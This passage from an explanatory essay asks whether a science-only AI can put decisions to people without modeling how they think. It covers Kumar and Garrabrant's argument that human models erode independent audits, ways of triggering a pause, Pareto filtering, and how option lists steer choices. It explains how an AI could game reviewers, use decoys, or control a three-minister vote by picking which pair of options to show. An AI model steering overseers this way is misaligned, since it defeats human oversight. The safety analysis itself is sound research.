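# Can a science-only AI ask people to choose without modeling how they think?

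## Science-only AI and the proposal that it ask people

A science-only AI is one whose builders restrict it to science, engineering and mathematics and keep it from learning much about human minds. The idea comes from AI safety research, which studies how to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm. Its supporters reason that an AI able to predict how people think has much of what it needs to fool them. They also point out that much of what people hope to get from advanced AI, such as better medicines and cheaper energy, depends on how molecules and machines behave and hardly at all on psychology.

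Scientific work often raises questions about what people want. When an engineer chooses between a cheap material and a durable one, no measurement can settle the choice. Such a step is a decision point, where the next move depends on what people value as well as on facts. The common proposal is that a science-only AI should stop at decision points and ask someone. To do that, the AI must notice that a choice needs a person, draw up options, decide which trade-offs to show and how to word them, explain the consequences of each option, and learn from the answers. Any of these tasks might require the knowledge about people that the builders deliberately left out.

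### The case against human models

*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) sets out the reasons for building AI without human models. Ramana Kumar worked at the AI company DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. A human model is anything inside an AI that lets it predict what people want, believe or do, whether its builders put it there or the AI learned it. Much safety research at the time aimed to make AI model people more. Because human goals are hard to write down, researchers proposed that an AI infer them from what people say, do and approve of.

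Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish people's actual preferences, meaning what they would want on reflection, from the procedures people use to evaluate things, such as giving approval after a quick look. A model that learns from yes-or-no verdicts learns the procedure, so an AI that works hard to satisfy the model may satisfy the procedure and miss the preference. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once someone optimises for it.

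Kumar and Garrabrant give the example of developers using an AI to design a mass transit system for a new city. The developers hope the AI is safe. They run it in a sandbox, first on made-up city data and then on stranger made-up data, and read the designs it produces. The designs look sensible and come with metrics and arguments in their favour. Kumar and Garrabrant say that whether the developers should then run the AI on the real city and build the result depends heavily on whether it used a human model. If the AI knows about transit but little about people, a design that looks good probably looks good because it is good. If it also knows what planners approve of, the design could look good because it matches what they approve of.

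Invented numbers can illustrate this point about conditional probability. Suppose half of the AI's designs are good, and reviewers pass 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Then 90% of the designs that pass are good. Now suppose the AI knows the reviewers well enough that 80% of its bad designs pass too. Then only about 53% of the designs that pass are good, and the reviewers have no sign that anything has changed because the designs they see all look sensible.

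The reviewers have lost an independent audit, which is a human check of an AI's output when nothing has shaped that output to pass the check. Kumar and Garrabrant describe this loss in terms of mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. A human model, they write, raises the mutual information between the AI's outputs and the judgement of the people who audit them. Ordinary optimisation against a model of approval is enough to cause this loss, even if the AI does not want to deceive anybody.

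Even without a human model, the audit is not fully independent, because developers also optimise. When reviewers reject an odd design, the developers debug the AI and run it again, and over many rounds they will tend to keep versions whose flaws the reviewers miss. Kumar and Garrabrant call this outer-loop optimisation. They consider it much weaker than in-loop optimisation, where the AI searches for designs that fit its model of what reviewers like, because in-loop selection happens far more often. A team might send back a few dozen designs in a year, while an AI could discard thousands before showing anyone the first. They compare an AI that has a human model to a student who studies old exam papers instead of the subject, so a teacher can infer less from the student's score as it rises.

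How much this matters depends on the kind of audit. A laboratory can charge and discharge a battery cell a thousand times, and no insight into the technicians will change the reading. The argument applies where people must judge by inspection, as with a plan for a city that does not exist yet, or when an AI gives them a set of options and asks which they prefer.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that a bug or misunderstanding could lead developers to build a system slightly different from the one they intended. "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space," they write. An AI that predicts its overseers' reactions in order to serve them would need only a small change to use those predictions to get its own way, hide what it is doing, or find loopholes that people overlook. An AI without such predictions would have to work out human psychology first. Garrabrant has since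 put more weight on how similar modelling and manipulation would look to an overseer. Someone inspecting an AI's internals might be able to tell thoughts about physics from thoughts about people, but would struggle to tell helpful thoughts about people from manipulative ones.

They did not call the case decisive. An AI without human models is harder to put to use, a point the researcher Rohin Shah has pressed further. Even a technical task reveals something about the people who set it, since a request to design a transit system implies that people will ride it. They advised deciding early in a design whether to model humans, because a human model is worth building very well or not at all.

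### The behaviorist genie and STEM AI

The idea is older than the 2019 argument. In the mid-2010s Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, described a "behaviorist genie" on Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covered AI alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "genie" for an AI that carries out orders and "sovereign" for one that pursues long-term goals on its own. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes a behaviorist genie as one that does not model human minds, or models them only in very limited ways (perhaps with an exception for a rough model of its programmers). It could still understand the material world well enough to invent nanotechnology.

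Evan Hubinger (2020), then also at MIRI, adapted the idea to machine learning in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. Developers would train a "STEM AI" purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would use transparency tools, which inspect a model's internal workings, to check that its reasoning stays within those problems. Hubinger expected such a model to be much less able to trick people. It could still bring enormous economic gains through work such as protein folding.

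Hubinger acknowledged gaps in the proposal. A very capable STEM AI would lack the skill of modeling people, but it might still have goals that set it against them, and it might build other models that do think about the outside world. It would also be no help with alignment research, which is partly about people, so it could speed up technology, including AI development, without making the resulting AI safer. Hubinger's model works on abstract problems that already specify the goal, so the question of asking people anything doesn't arise.

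Current science systems are far from either design, because most of them run on large language models, which learn from human text. *AI时代，需要怎样的机器科学家？* (江, 2026) describes a robotic chemistry laboratory in China where a large model reads papers and interprets what researchers need, while small specialised models do the calculations. Only the small models resemble STEM AI. The AI agents presented in *Closing the empirical loop* (2025), which run whole studies with human participants, are further still from either design.

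Developers might get closer to a science-only AI by filtering its training data. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical material one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. For their largest models, the filter slowed progress in medicine as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing power would have, and it worked better as models grew. That is encouraging, but medicine is a fairly compact subject. Knowledge of people appears in nearly every novel, email and news report, and in any scientific paper that explains why its result matters, so a filter for it would have to remove far more of the training data.

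### What a mission leaves undecided

Suppose someone builds a science-only AI, and a government asks it to design batteries that store wind and solar power for the national grid. Chemistry can't settle which working battery the country should have, even though the task seems to involve almost no psychology. *ChargeBD* (2026), a paper on AI agents for battery development, lists what grid storage has to be judged on besides efficiency, including duration, safety, lifetime, siting, capital cost and reliability. These criteria conflict, so a safer design may cost more, and a cheaper one may wear out in ten years or take up land beside a village. The AI could measure fire risk and electricity bills precisely without finding out how much extra risk a lower bill is worth.

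People can hide this problem by answering it in advance, as they did in one battery project. 上观新闻's *AI提出给电池加维生素C，打破人类思维定式，助我国科学家取得突破* (2026), a Shanghai news story, describes an AI agent that searched hundreds of thousands of substances for an additive to iron-chromium flow batteries, which keep their energy in tanks of liquid and are well suited to storing wind and solar power. The agent ranked vitamin C first. The researchers half doubted it, but ran the experiment and found that it worked. Storage stations now use the new recipe, which increases capacity by 5% and lowers cost by 20%. The team had set the aims before the search began: a wider operating range, higher energy density and cheaper storage. They were also lucky that capacity and cost improved together, so nobody had to say how much of one they would give up for the other.

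The aims people state at the start seldom cover everything that comes up later. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) discusses MatterGen, a system that generates candidate materials to fit the properties its users specify. Before using such a tool, battery scientists must still judge which bottleneck most limits their field. According to *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026), no AI can derive such judgements from the metric it is optimising. Yet as an AI gains independence, it has to make more of them itself. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) grades systems from 0 to 5 by how little people intervene. At level 4, a system frames its own subsidiary questions within a broad domain that people have defined, as it would in the battery mission.

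Values affect the method as well as the goal. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, give the example of deciding how much evidence is enough when an error would have serious consequences. For the grid, that means deciding how many cells must survive testing before a battery is installed next to a school. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) makes the same point about machine learning, where technical choices favour qualities the builders find desirable. An AI that screens electrolytes for fire hazard can be tuned to raise fewer false alarms or to miss fewer real dangers. Past a certain point, reducing one kind of error increases the other, so somebody has to decide which is worse.

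Asking is the usual remedy. Arbital lists this as one advantage of an AI with limited tasks, which can query its user before and during the work, provided it recognises when a situation is ambiguous. Heidari and Mohseni also argue that even an AI that perfectly predicted what people value should not settle questions of value for them. They observe that if a machine could forecast an election with certainty, announcing the winner would still not replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and choosing.

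A system can appear to ask people without meeting that standard. The robot-navigation research system in *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* refers every decision about research direction to "kkanbu", a program that holds one researcher's taste. The system does consult something outside its own metric, but it is consulting a model of a human.

### Four kinds of knowledge about people

However, asking good questions may require the knowledge that the builders removed. To put a useful question about batteries to an official, an AI has to pick out the differences the official would care about and avoid words the official would misread. In a long exchange on the Arbital page, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted that an AI could carry out instructions without predicting its user about as well as an AI that guesses the instructions and never asks. Yudkowsky replied that some parts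 of what people want are much easier to specify than others. He said an AI could make a burrito, for example, without predicting what humanity would think of AI burrito-making in the long run. If Christiano is right, an AI that asks good questions has to model people and is no longer science-only, so the danger of manipulation returns. Arbital lists an unsolved problem of this kind, which is how to have an AI explain things to its programmers without treating the programmers as something to optimise. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* goes further and reports great difficulty in drawing any principled line between giving people information and manipulating them.

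Put that way, the objection treats knowledge of people as a single thing that an AI either has or lacks. Dividing that knowledge into four kinds makes the objection easier to test. This is only a working division, and none of the authors named so far makes it.

- *Knowledge of conventions* consists of fixed facts about how to display information, such as language, units and length. The energy ministry reads English, counts in megawatt-hours and wants two pages.
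- *Knowledge of concerns* means knowing which outcomes people care about and roughly how much. People mind a great deal about fires near their homes and very little about the colour of the casing.
- *Knowledge of understanding* means knowing what a reader already believes and what they will take a statement to mean. An official who reads "20-year lifetime" may picture a battery that works like new for twenty years, where the engineer meant one that still holds most of its charge at the end.
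- *Knowledge of response* is the ability to predict how a reader's choice changes with what they see. An AI with this knowledge could tell, for instance, that the official will more often pick the expensive design if the fire statistics come before the price.

The claim that an AI must "model human understanding" in order to ask could mean that it must know that people fear fires, how they read the word "lifetime", or which order of figures will tip their decision. These are separate claims about concerns, understanding and response, and one can be true while another is false. A list of public concerns doesn't show how anyone reads a technical term, and an AI could know every common misreading in the energy ministry without knowing which battery the minister will choose.

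Some kinds of knowledge about people are also more dangerous than others. Kumar and Garrabrant feared that an AI could use a psychological model to infer what mistakes people might make, what they would overlook and how they would react. Knowledge of how people respond contributes the most to such a model, since manipulation depends on knowing which presentation produces which choice, while knowledge of units and page lengths contributes almost nothing.

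## Deciding when to stop and ask

Before an AI can ask people to choose, it has to recognize which choices to ask about. An AI that designs a grid battery makes thousands of choices. Measurement or calculation settles nearly all of them, but nothing marks the few that depend on what people value. Arbital lists querying the user as an open problem, partly because the AI must decide what deserves a question. Researchers have built or proposed four ways to trigger a pause, which differ in how much the AI must know about people: checkpoints that people fix in advance, a threshold on the system's own uncertainty, a test for whether the request leaves a preference unspecified, and a pause that the researcher starts.

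### Checkpoints fixed in advance

The simplest trigger makes the system stop at stages of the work that people have listed, whatever it has found. *HLER* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a system that automates economics research and has two such stops. A researcher picks the research question from candidates the system has generated, and later decides whether the finished paper is good enough to publish. In 12 of 14 runs, the system did everything else without help.

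Gates like these require almost nothing of the AI, because the people who write the list supply the knowledge of what people care about. But the list's writers have to guess which stages will raise questions of value, and the system will not stop for any such question that comes up between gates. HLER chooses a statistical model between its gates, and Zhu and Wang themselves point out that research teams with the same data and the same question can reach different estimates because they model the data differently. In a battery project, the list might include choosing the chemistry but leave out the step where the AI decides how many cells must survive testing.

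One experiment bears on whether adding more gates, the obvious repair, works. In *AutoResearchClaw*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) present a system that takes machine-learning research from an idea to a finished paper in 23 stages. They ran it on ten topics in seven modes, which differed in where the system received expert advice. The advice came from a script, not from live researchers. Each valid paper received a score from 1 to 10, with 5 as the pass mark.

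| Mode | Stages with advice | Valid papers | Mean score | Valid papers that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | none | 8 of 10 | 4.03 | 25.0% |
| Gate-Only | 3 fixed checkpoints | 10 of 10 | 5.03 | 50.0% |
| Pre-Experiment | 3 early stages | 8 of 10 | 4.28 | 37.5% |
| Post-Experiment | 3 late stages | 6 of 10 | 5.08 | 50.0% |
| CoPilot | 6 chosen stages | 8 of 10 | 7.27 | 87.5% |
| Thorough | 8 phase boundaries | 7 of 10 | 4.86 | 42.9% |
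| Step-by-Step | all 23 stages | 10 of 10 | 5.19 | 50.0% |

Stopping at every stage did hardly better than stopping at three, while six well-chosen stops did best by a wide margin. Liu and colleagues think that approvals at unimportant stages add noise. (They report 19 interventions for CoPilot and 29 for Step-by-Step in the text, but 6 and 23 in the table.) Ten topics are too few to rank the middle modes. The scripted advice was also technical. For one topic, it was to check that the methods being compared gave different results at all. Advice like that makes a paper sounder, but the experiment doesn't show whether the stops came where somebody's values were at stake.

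### A threshold on the system's uncertainty

A system could instead estimate how unsure it is and pause whenever the estimate passes a threshold. AutoResearchClaw does this with SmartPause, which adjusts the threshold with experience. The system pauses more often at stages where the researcher has tended to overrule it, and carries on alone where the researcher has usually approved. This record of approvals is a small human model, since it lets the system predict what a person will do. If a busy researcher approves everything, the system could wrongly learn to stop asking. Liu and colleagues did not test SmartPause on its own, so nobody knows how much it contributed to CoPilot's score.

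Uncertainty about facts is a poor sign that a step needs a value judgement. Suppose an AI stops to ask whenever its uncertainty passes a threshold. If it knows exactly what two batteries will cost and how often each will catch fire, it won't stop, even though someone still has to weigh cost against fire risk to choose between them. If it is unsure how fast an electrolyte degrades, it will stop and ask an official, who can't help because only another experiment can answer the question.

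Language models also often fail to notice gaps in what they know. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 300 tasks with missing, ambiguous or contradictory requirements, and a tool for asking about them. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% when it had all the information and 39% when it had to work out what to ask. GPT-5.4 fell from 86% to 17%. In one common failure, the agent confidently held a wrong belief and never noticed that anything was missing. Each gap had a single correct answer, so the benchmark did not include the harder case in which the answer depends on someone's values.

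Asking everything at the start would not solve the problem either, because many gaps only become apparent once the work is under way. When Opus 4.6 could read the task description but not explore the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. Trinh and colleagues found that rewarding a smaller model for well-aimed questions made it better at asking, and the improvement carried over to a different kind of task. But someone still had to decide which gaps counted before the training could reward any questions.

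It would help if the AI's uncertainty covered what people want as well as how batteries behave, but the AI would then need estimates of what people might want and how much a mistake matters. If it assigns a 70% probability to a preference, it should probably go ahead when the preference concerns the colour of the casing and stop when it concerns the risk of fire.

### What an answer is worth

Decision theorists in the 1960s developed a measure that takes account of both the uncertainty and the stakes. The value of information is the amount by which an answer can be expected to improve a decision. The rule is to ask when this gain exceeds the cost of asking. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to AI agents that must choose between acting and putting a question to the user. In words, the formula is:

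value of asking = (expected payoff of choosing after the answer) − (expected payoff of the best choice now)

Suppose the AI has two battery designs and thinks there is a 0.4 chance that people weigh fire risk heavily. Design A is worth 10 if they do not and 2 if they do. Design B is worth 8 if they do not and 7 if they do.

- Without asking, A has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8, and B has 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 7 = 7.6. The AI should build B.
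- With the answer, the AI builds A if people do not weigh fire risk heavily, for a payoff of 10, and B if they do, for a payoff of 7. Before it hears the answer, it can expect 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 7 = 8.8.
- Asking is therefore worth up to 8.8 − 7.6 = 1.2, and the AI should ask if the question costs less than that.

Under this rule, the AI should ask even if it is certain of every fact about both batteries. But the 0.4 is a probability about people, and the payoffs depend on how much people would mind a fire or a higher bill. Both require knowledge of people's concerns, and the rule can fail without any sign of error when that knowledge is wrong. If the AI sets the probability at 0.1 instead of 0.4, design A looks best at 9.2 and asking is worth only 0.5. Since asking subtracts 1 from the payoff, the AI would build the riskier battery without asking. If nobody has told it that people mind fires,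 it sets the probability at zero, and asking has no value. So an AI that knows nothing about people's concerns asks no questions under this rule, instead of asking more to make up for its ignorance.

A ministry could supply these numbers, so the AI doesn't have to work them out to apply the rule. The AI also doesn't need to predict how people respond to questions if it can assume that they answer accurately. Dong and colleagues' agent, by contrast, uses a language model to estimate what the user wants and to simulate how the user would answer each question, which is a human model by any definition.

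The value-of-information method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, which covered guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. A confidence threshold sometimes came close, but only after retuning. In one set of tests, the best threshold was 0.9 when the penalty per question was 0.01, and 0.5 when it was 0.10. When the penalty was 0.20, an agent that never asked questions did better than the value-of-information method. The language models' probability estimates were less reliable for medical diagnosis than for guessing animals, which is worrying because errors in diagnosis do more harm.

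### A test for open preferences

A system can also check whether the request itself leaves a preference open. It compares the request with the options in view and pauses when several options fit or when the request omits a detail it needs. In *Morae*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) built an agent of this kind to help blind and low-vision people operate websites. In an earlier field study with four people, one participant asked for the cheapest sparkling water, and the agent in that study picked one of several at the same price without mentioning that they came in different flavours. In 95% of the cases like this that the researchers asked about, the participants had not realised there was a choice.

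At each step, Morae generates and answers questions, such as whether more than one item fits the request. If an answer reveals an open choice, it checks whether it has enough detail for the user to decide. If it does, it pauses. Otherwise, it gathers more detail. Peng and colleagues compared this method with four others on 256 web tasks, half of which needed a pause. Precision is the share of pauses that were necessary and came at the right step, and recall is the share of necessary pauses that the agent made. F1 is a single score that is high only when both are high.

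| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to pause when preferences are unclear | 60.0% | 18.6% | 28.4% |
| Self-questioning at the first step only | 30.2% | 40.8% | 34.8% |
| New self-questioning at every step | 32.6% | 57.9% | 41.7% |
| OpenAI's Operator, a commercial web agent | 58.7% | 59.1% | 59.0% |
| Morae (self-questioning at every step, with planning) | 59.7% | 69.8% | 64.4% |

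A model simply told to pause when preferences were unclear missed four out of five cases. Morae still missed three in ten, and four in ten of its pauses were unnecessary or badly timed. In a separate trial, ten blind and low-vision people made more choices that matched their preferences with Morae than with Operator (an average of 4.03 against 2.98). They also took about 50% longer with Morae, at 129 seconds per task against 87.

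Morae ran on GPT-4o, now an old model, but newer agents still ask poorly. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate phones, the best agent asked about just 44.3% of the details that only the user could provide. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers, agents asked 609 questions, of which 24% were about a requirement the user had left out and 53% were about something the user had already stated.

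To apply the test, a science-only AI could compare a specification with a list of designs without any psychology, but it would also need to know which differences matter. A thousand designs might meet the ministry's specification, and any two of them will differ in something, such as the number of bolts. An AI that paused at every difference would never finish. Morae avoids this because it can answer its own questions with "not important and proceed". Deciding that flavour matters to a shopper and that some other detail does not requires knowing what people care about, which GPT-4o learned from human text.

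People can do part of this work by describing the situations that call for a pause. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) lists such situations for a biology research system. The system stops when the user's intent is ambiguous, when the next steps lead in incompatible directions, or when the same evidence supports competing conclusions. It still has to recognise these situations, and how well it does so is an open question because Weidener and colleagues benchmarked only its data analysis.

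### A pause that the researcher starts

The remaining option leaves the decision to a person, and the AI needs no knowledge of people. In *The Socratic PAUSE*, Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) propose a protocol in which researchers who work with AI pause at four points: when choosing a hypothesis from a brainstorm, when testing a method, when turning a result into a claim, and when including that claim in a paper, proposal or thesis. The protocol also calls for a pause at any stage when an unchecked assumption supports several conclusions or when the AI's contribution goes beyond the researcher's expertise.

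During the pause, the researcher states exactly what the AI has proposed and looks for a challenge that could change the decision. The researcher then identifies hidden assumptions and rival explanations, and checks the evidence against something outside the AI, such as a source or an experiment. Finally, the researcher decides whether to accept, revise, reject or defer the proposal, and records why. The protocol addresses whether the evidence supports a claim, so a battery team would have to add questions about whose interests a design serves. Celik and Al-Hashimi have not yet tested it.

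The weak point of relying on researchers to pause the AI is that they have to know there is a reason to. The shoppers in Morae's field study could not object to a choice they didn't know the agent had made. *Querying the User*, a textbook section on artint.info, similarly explains that users can't volunteer everything an AI needs because they don't know what is relevant or which words to use. A science-only AI could rule out every low-fire-risk battery in the first hour of its search, and a researcher who saw only the shortlist would have no reason to pause it. Celik and Al-Hashimi cite a survey of 319 office workers in which those with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking, so people may pause the AI less often as it improves.

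### The cost of a person's attention

All these triggers take up the time of the people who answer. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, study several agents that share one person. In their model, each agent lacks one requirement for its task and can search old records for it, do other work, or ask. The person is available only some of the time and answers one question per period, so each question delays the others. If the person is available half the time and two agents can do nothing but wait, the second question waits two extra periods on average.

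The AI should count this delay as part of the loss from asking. In the battery example, the answer was worth 1.2. If interrupting the official loses 0.5, the AI should ask. If the question also delays another agent's question, losing 1 more, the total loss is 1.5, and the AI should build design B without asking. An agent therefore can't tell from its own uncertainty alone whether to ask. Wang and colleagues also show that an agent with other work to do should sometimes ask sooner, because it can keep working while it waits.

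They tested a policy that takes these delays into account on 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, measuring the total penalty for delay, searching and interruption. The policy's average penalty was within 0.07% of the optimum, and 18% to 31% below that of three simple rules, such as always asking the most urgent question. They then gave purchasing tasks to real AI agents, with a script in place of the manager. When the manager was rarely available and searching carried a high penalty, the policy's average penalty was 11.2% lower than that of a policy that ignored the other agents. When the manager was always available and searching still carried a high penalty, the two policies did equally well. The agents did not have to discover that a requirement was missing, so the experiment provides little evidence about noticing value judgements.

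None of these experiments tested a system without a model of how people think. Morae ran on GPT-4o, AutoResearchClaw on GPT-5.3-codex, and the purchasing agents on gpt-6.1-sol, all language models trained on human text. A science-only AI would probably detect fewer of the choices that people care about, unless its builders specified what to look for.

A science-only AI would also have trouble using Wang and colleagues' main method for sparing people's attention, which is to search the records before asking. A ministry's past decisions show what its officials want, and an AI that read enough of them could start to predict the next one. Withholding those records preserves the restriction on what the AI knows about people, but the same few officials then have to answer more questions.

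## Choosing the options and trade-offs to show

One way to choose which options to show a person seems to need no model of how people think. The AI computes the consequences of every battery design it has found, discards any design that another equals or beats on every count, and shows the rest. It doesn't have to decide how much a fire matters compared with a dollar, because the official decides that by choosing.

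### Discarding dominated designs

The rule for discarding designs is Pareto dominance. One design dominates another if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. A design that no other design dominates is Pareto-optimal, as *Lower Bounds for the Average and Smoothed Number of Pareto Optima* (2011) defines the term. Suppose battery B costs less than battery D, catches fire less often and takes up less land. Then D can be discarded, because nobody who cares only about those three things has a reason to prefer it. According to Bai, Chao and colleagues (1998), in *On the Variance of the Number of Maxima in Random Vectors*, people often use Pareto dominance to choose when they have not ranked their criteria by importance.

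The filter does need a little information about people's concerns, namely that cost, fires and land are what matter and that less of each is better. Someone at the ministry could supply this in a sentence or two. The AI doesn't need to know how officials read a table or what would sway them.

But the filter often leaves far too many designs. Suppose the AI has n random designs and scores each on d attributes that have nothing to do with one another. Barndorff-Nielsen and Sobel worked out the average number of survivors in 1966, and Bai and colleagues built on their result. One way to write it is:

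E(n, d) = E(1, d−1)/1 + E(2, d−1)/2 + … + E(n, d−1)/n, with E(n, 1) = 1

The formula follows from ranking the designs from best to worst on one attribute. Only a design ranked ahead of the kth can dominate it, and it does so if it also beats the kth on all the other attributes. So the kth design survives if it is Pareto-optimal among the first k designs on the remaining d−1 attributes. On average, E(k, d−1) of those k designs are Pareto-optimal on these attributes, and the kth is as likely as any other to be one of them, so its chance of surviving is E(k, d−1)/k. Adding up these chances for all the designs gives the average number of survivors. With one attribute, only the best design survives, so with two the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, or about 10 for 10,000 designs.

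| Attributes | Average survivors out of 10,000 designs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 49 |
| 4 | 165 |
| 5 | 426 |
| 7 | 1,633 |
| 10 | 4,947 |

The number of attributes matters much more than the number of designs. With three attributes, an average of 49 out of 10,000 designs survive the filter. Searching a million designs raises that average only to 104, while adding a fourth attribute to the search of 10,000 raises it to 165. *ChargeBD* lists at least seven criteria for grid storage, counting efficiency. With ten attributes, about half of all designs survive, so the filter does little to narrow the choice.

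Real attributes are seldom independent. Fewer designs survive than the formula predicts if attributes tend to improve together, as capacity and cost did with the vitamin C additive, and more survive if they conflict, as cost and safety often do in batteries.

### Shortening the list

No official will read 165 battery designs, so someone has to cut the list to perhaps five. Four simple rules for doing this require very different amounts of knowledge about people.

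| Rule | How it works | What it requires knowing about people |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | Pick five survivors by lot | Nothing more than the filter does |
| Even spacing | Sort the survivors by one attribute and pick at equal steps | Which attribute to sort by |
| Clustering | Group similar designs and show one from each group | How big a difference on one attribute matches a given difference on another |
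| Predicted preference | Show the designs the official is most likely to want | What this official wants, in some detail |

A random draw can't favour any design, but it could easily miss the only one that never catches fire. Picking designs at even intervals of cost guarantees a cheap one, an expensive one and some in between. However, it ignores the other attributes, so it could skip a design that costs a million dollars more than the next cheaper one and has half as many fires.

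Clustering looks like pure geometry, but it depends on a choice of scale. Take three invented designs:

- A costs $90 million, has 8 fires per 10,000 site-years (10,000 sites running for one year) and covers 1 hectare.
- B costs $110 million, has 3 fires and covers 1.5 hectares.
- C costs $150 million, has no fires and covers 4 hectares.

If the AI measures the ordinary straight-line distance between these sets of numbers, A and B are about 21 apart and B and C about 40 apart, so it would group A with B. If it instead counts fires per 100,000 site-years, the fire rates become 80, 30 and 0. A and B are then 54 apart and B and C are 50 apart, so it would group B with C. The batteries are the same, but an official who sees one design from each group could get a different pair because of a unit that seemed to be just a convention.

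Rescaling every attribute to run from 0 to 1 still makes a strong judgment about how much fires matter, because it treats the gap between the best and worst designs on land as equal to the gap between the best and worst on fires. The ministry could instead state its own exchange rate, for example that one fire per 10,000 site-years counts as much as $5 million. The AI would then hold a number about people's concerns, but other people could read and dispute it, and it would not be a prediction of how an official will react to a page.

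Predicting what the official wants produces the most convenient list of options but does the most damage. It is the in-loop optimisation that Kumar and Garrabrant warned about, and it leaves the official without an independent audit.

### How a list can move a choice

A short list can also steer its reader, even when every figure is correct. The best-known example is the decoy effect, also called the attraction effect. In *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) asked 153 business students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, television sets and film, each described by two attributes. In one question, a six-pack of beer with a quality rating of 50 cost $1.80, and one with a rating of 70 cost $2.60. Some students also saw a third beer, rated 70 and priced at $3.00. The $2.60 beer dominates this third beer, but the $1.80 beer does not, because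 its quality is lower.

These decoys received only 2% of the choices. Yet when Huber and colleagues compared different groups of students, adding a decoy raised the share of the option that dominated it by about 9 percentage points on average. When 93 of the students chose again two weeks later without the decoys, the difference was only 3 points, perhaps because many repeated their earlier answers. Most theories of choice at the time assumed that adding an option could never make people more likely to pick an existing one.

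Researchers dispute how far the decoy effect extends. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, ran 19 studies with things that people could see, taste or recognise, and found no decoy effect in any of them. When they added watered-down grape Kool-Aid to a choice between cherry and grape, the share choosing normal grape fell from 53% to 39%. They then offered 507 people a choice of gambles. Adding a decoy raised the share choosing the riskier gamble from 14% to 28% when the odds were given as numbers, but only from 24% to 26% when they were shown as a shaded part of a wheel.

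A much larger experiment found the effect in charts too. Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, gave 2,293 people choices among consumer goods and varied the layout, the order and whether the figures appeared as numbers or bars. The effect appeared in 23 of 24 combinations. People chose the option the decoy favoured about 1.5 times as often as its rival, and the effect was stronger with numbers than with bars. It was weaker for apartments, cars and laptops than for paper towels and highlighters. Hasan and colleagues had picked the last two because an earlier study had found large effects with them. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* (2025) describes the effect as robust when people judge value and inconsistent when they judge shapes by eye.

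A ministry's table of costs and fire rates is close to the conditions in which decoys work best. But the participants were choosing highlighters for a small payment, and an official who spends a month on a battery contract may be harder to sway. Psychologists also disagree about why decoys work. Huber and colleagues suggested that a decoy can widen the range of an attribute and so make a fixed difference on it look smaller. In *The attraction effect and its explanations*, Castillo (2017) found instead that people gave more weight to an attribute when its range widened. Castillo tested risky choices, and also found a smaller decoy effect than earlier work had suggested and large differences between individuals.

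The Pareto filter gives some protection against decoys because a standard decoy is a dominated option, which the filter removes. But it keeps options that only just escape being dominated. Suppose a design covers as much land as B and costs $25 million more, but has 2.9 fires where B has 3. The filter keeps it because it has slightly fewer fires. Few people would choose it, but it could make B look like a bargain. Huber and colleagues expected near-decoys to work in shops, where a $250 jacket that nobody buys might help sell one at $150, though they did not test this. An engineer could tell the AI to drop any design that another nearly dominates. The AI could follow this rule without knowing anything about decoys, but a person would have to decide what counts as "nearly".

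Leaving options out is more powerful than adding bad ones. Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015), in *Cartography of pathways*, a paper about how scientists should advise governments, quote the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who wrote that the "definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power". Political scientists call this agenda control. It can work even if nobody misreads anything or changes their mind. Suppose three ministers vote on the batteries:

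- The finance minister prefers A to B and B to C.
- The energy minister prefers B to C and C to A.
- The environment minister prefers C to A and A to B.

If the AI shows only A and B, A wins by two votes to one. If it shows only B and C, B wins. If it shows only A and C, C wins. The choice of pair therefore determines which battery wins, even though the ministers vote sincerely on accurate information each time.

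To exploit this, an AI would need to know how each minister ranks the designs, but not how a minister reacts to wording or layout. So knowing people's concerns can be harmful, especially when the AI knows them for each voter. It could completely control a three-person vote if it knew what each voter cares about, though knowing only what the public cares about would give it little power.

### Where the attributes come from

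So far the attributes have come from the ministry's index card. If the card omits an attribute, the filter can delete the best design without leaving a trace. This invented table adds a fourth design, D, and a fourth attribute, the number of people who lose their homes to the mines that supply each battery.

| Design | Cost ($ million) | Fires per 10,000 site-years | Land (hectares) | People displaced by mining |
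|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 8 | 1 | 2,000 |
| B | 110 | 3 | 1.5 | 1,500 |
| C | 150 | 0 | 4 | 500 |
| D | 115 | 4 | 1.6 | 0 |

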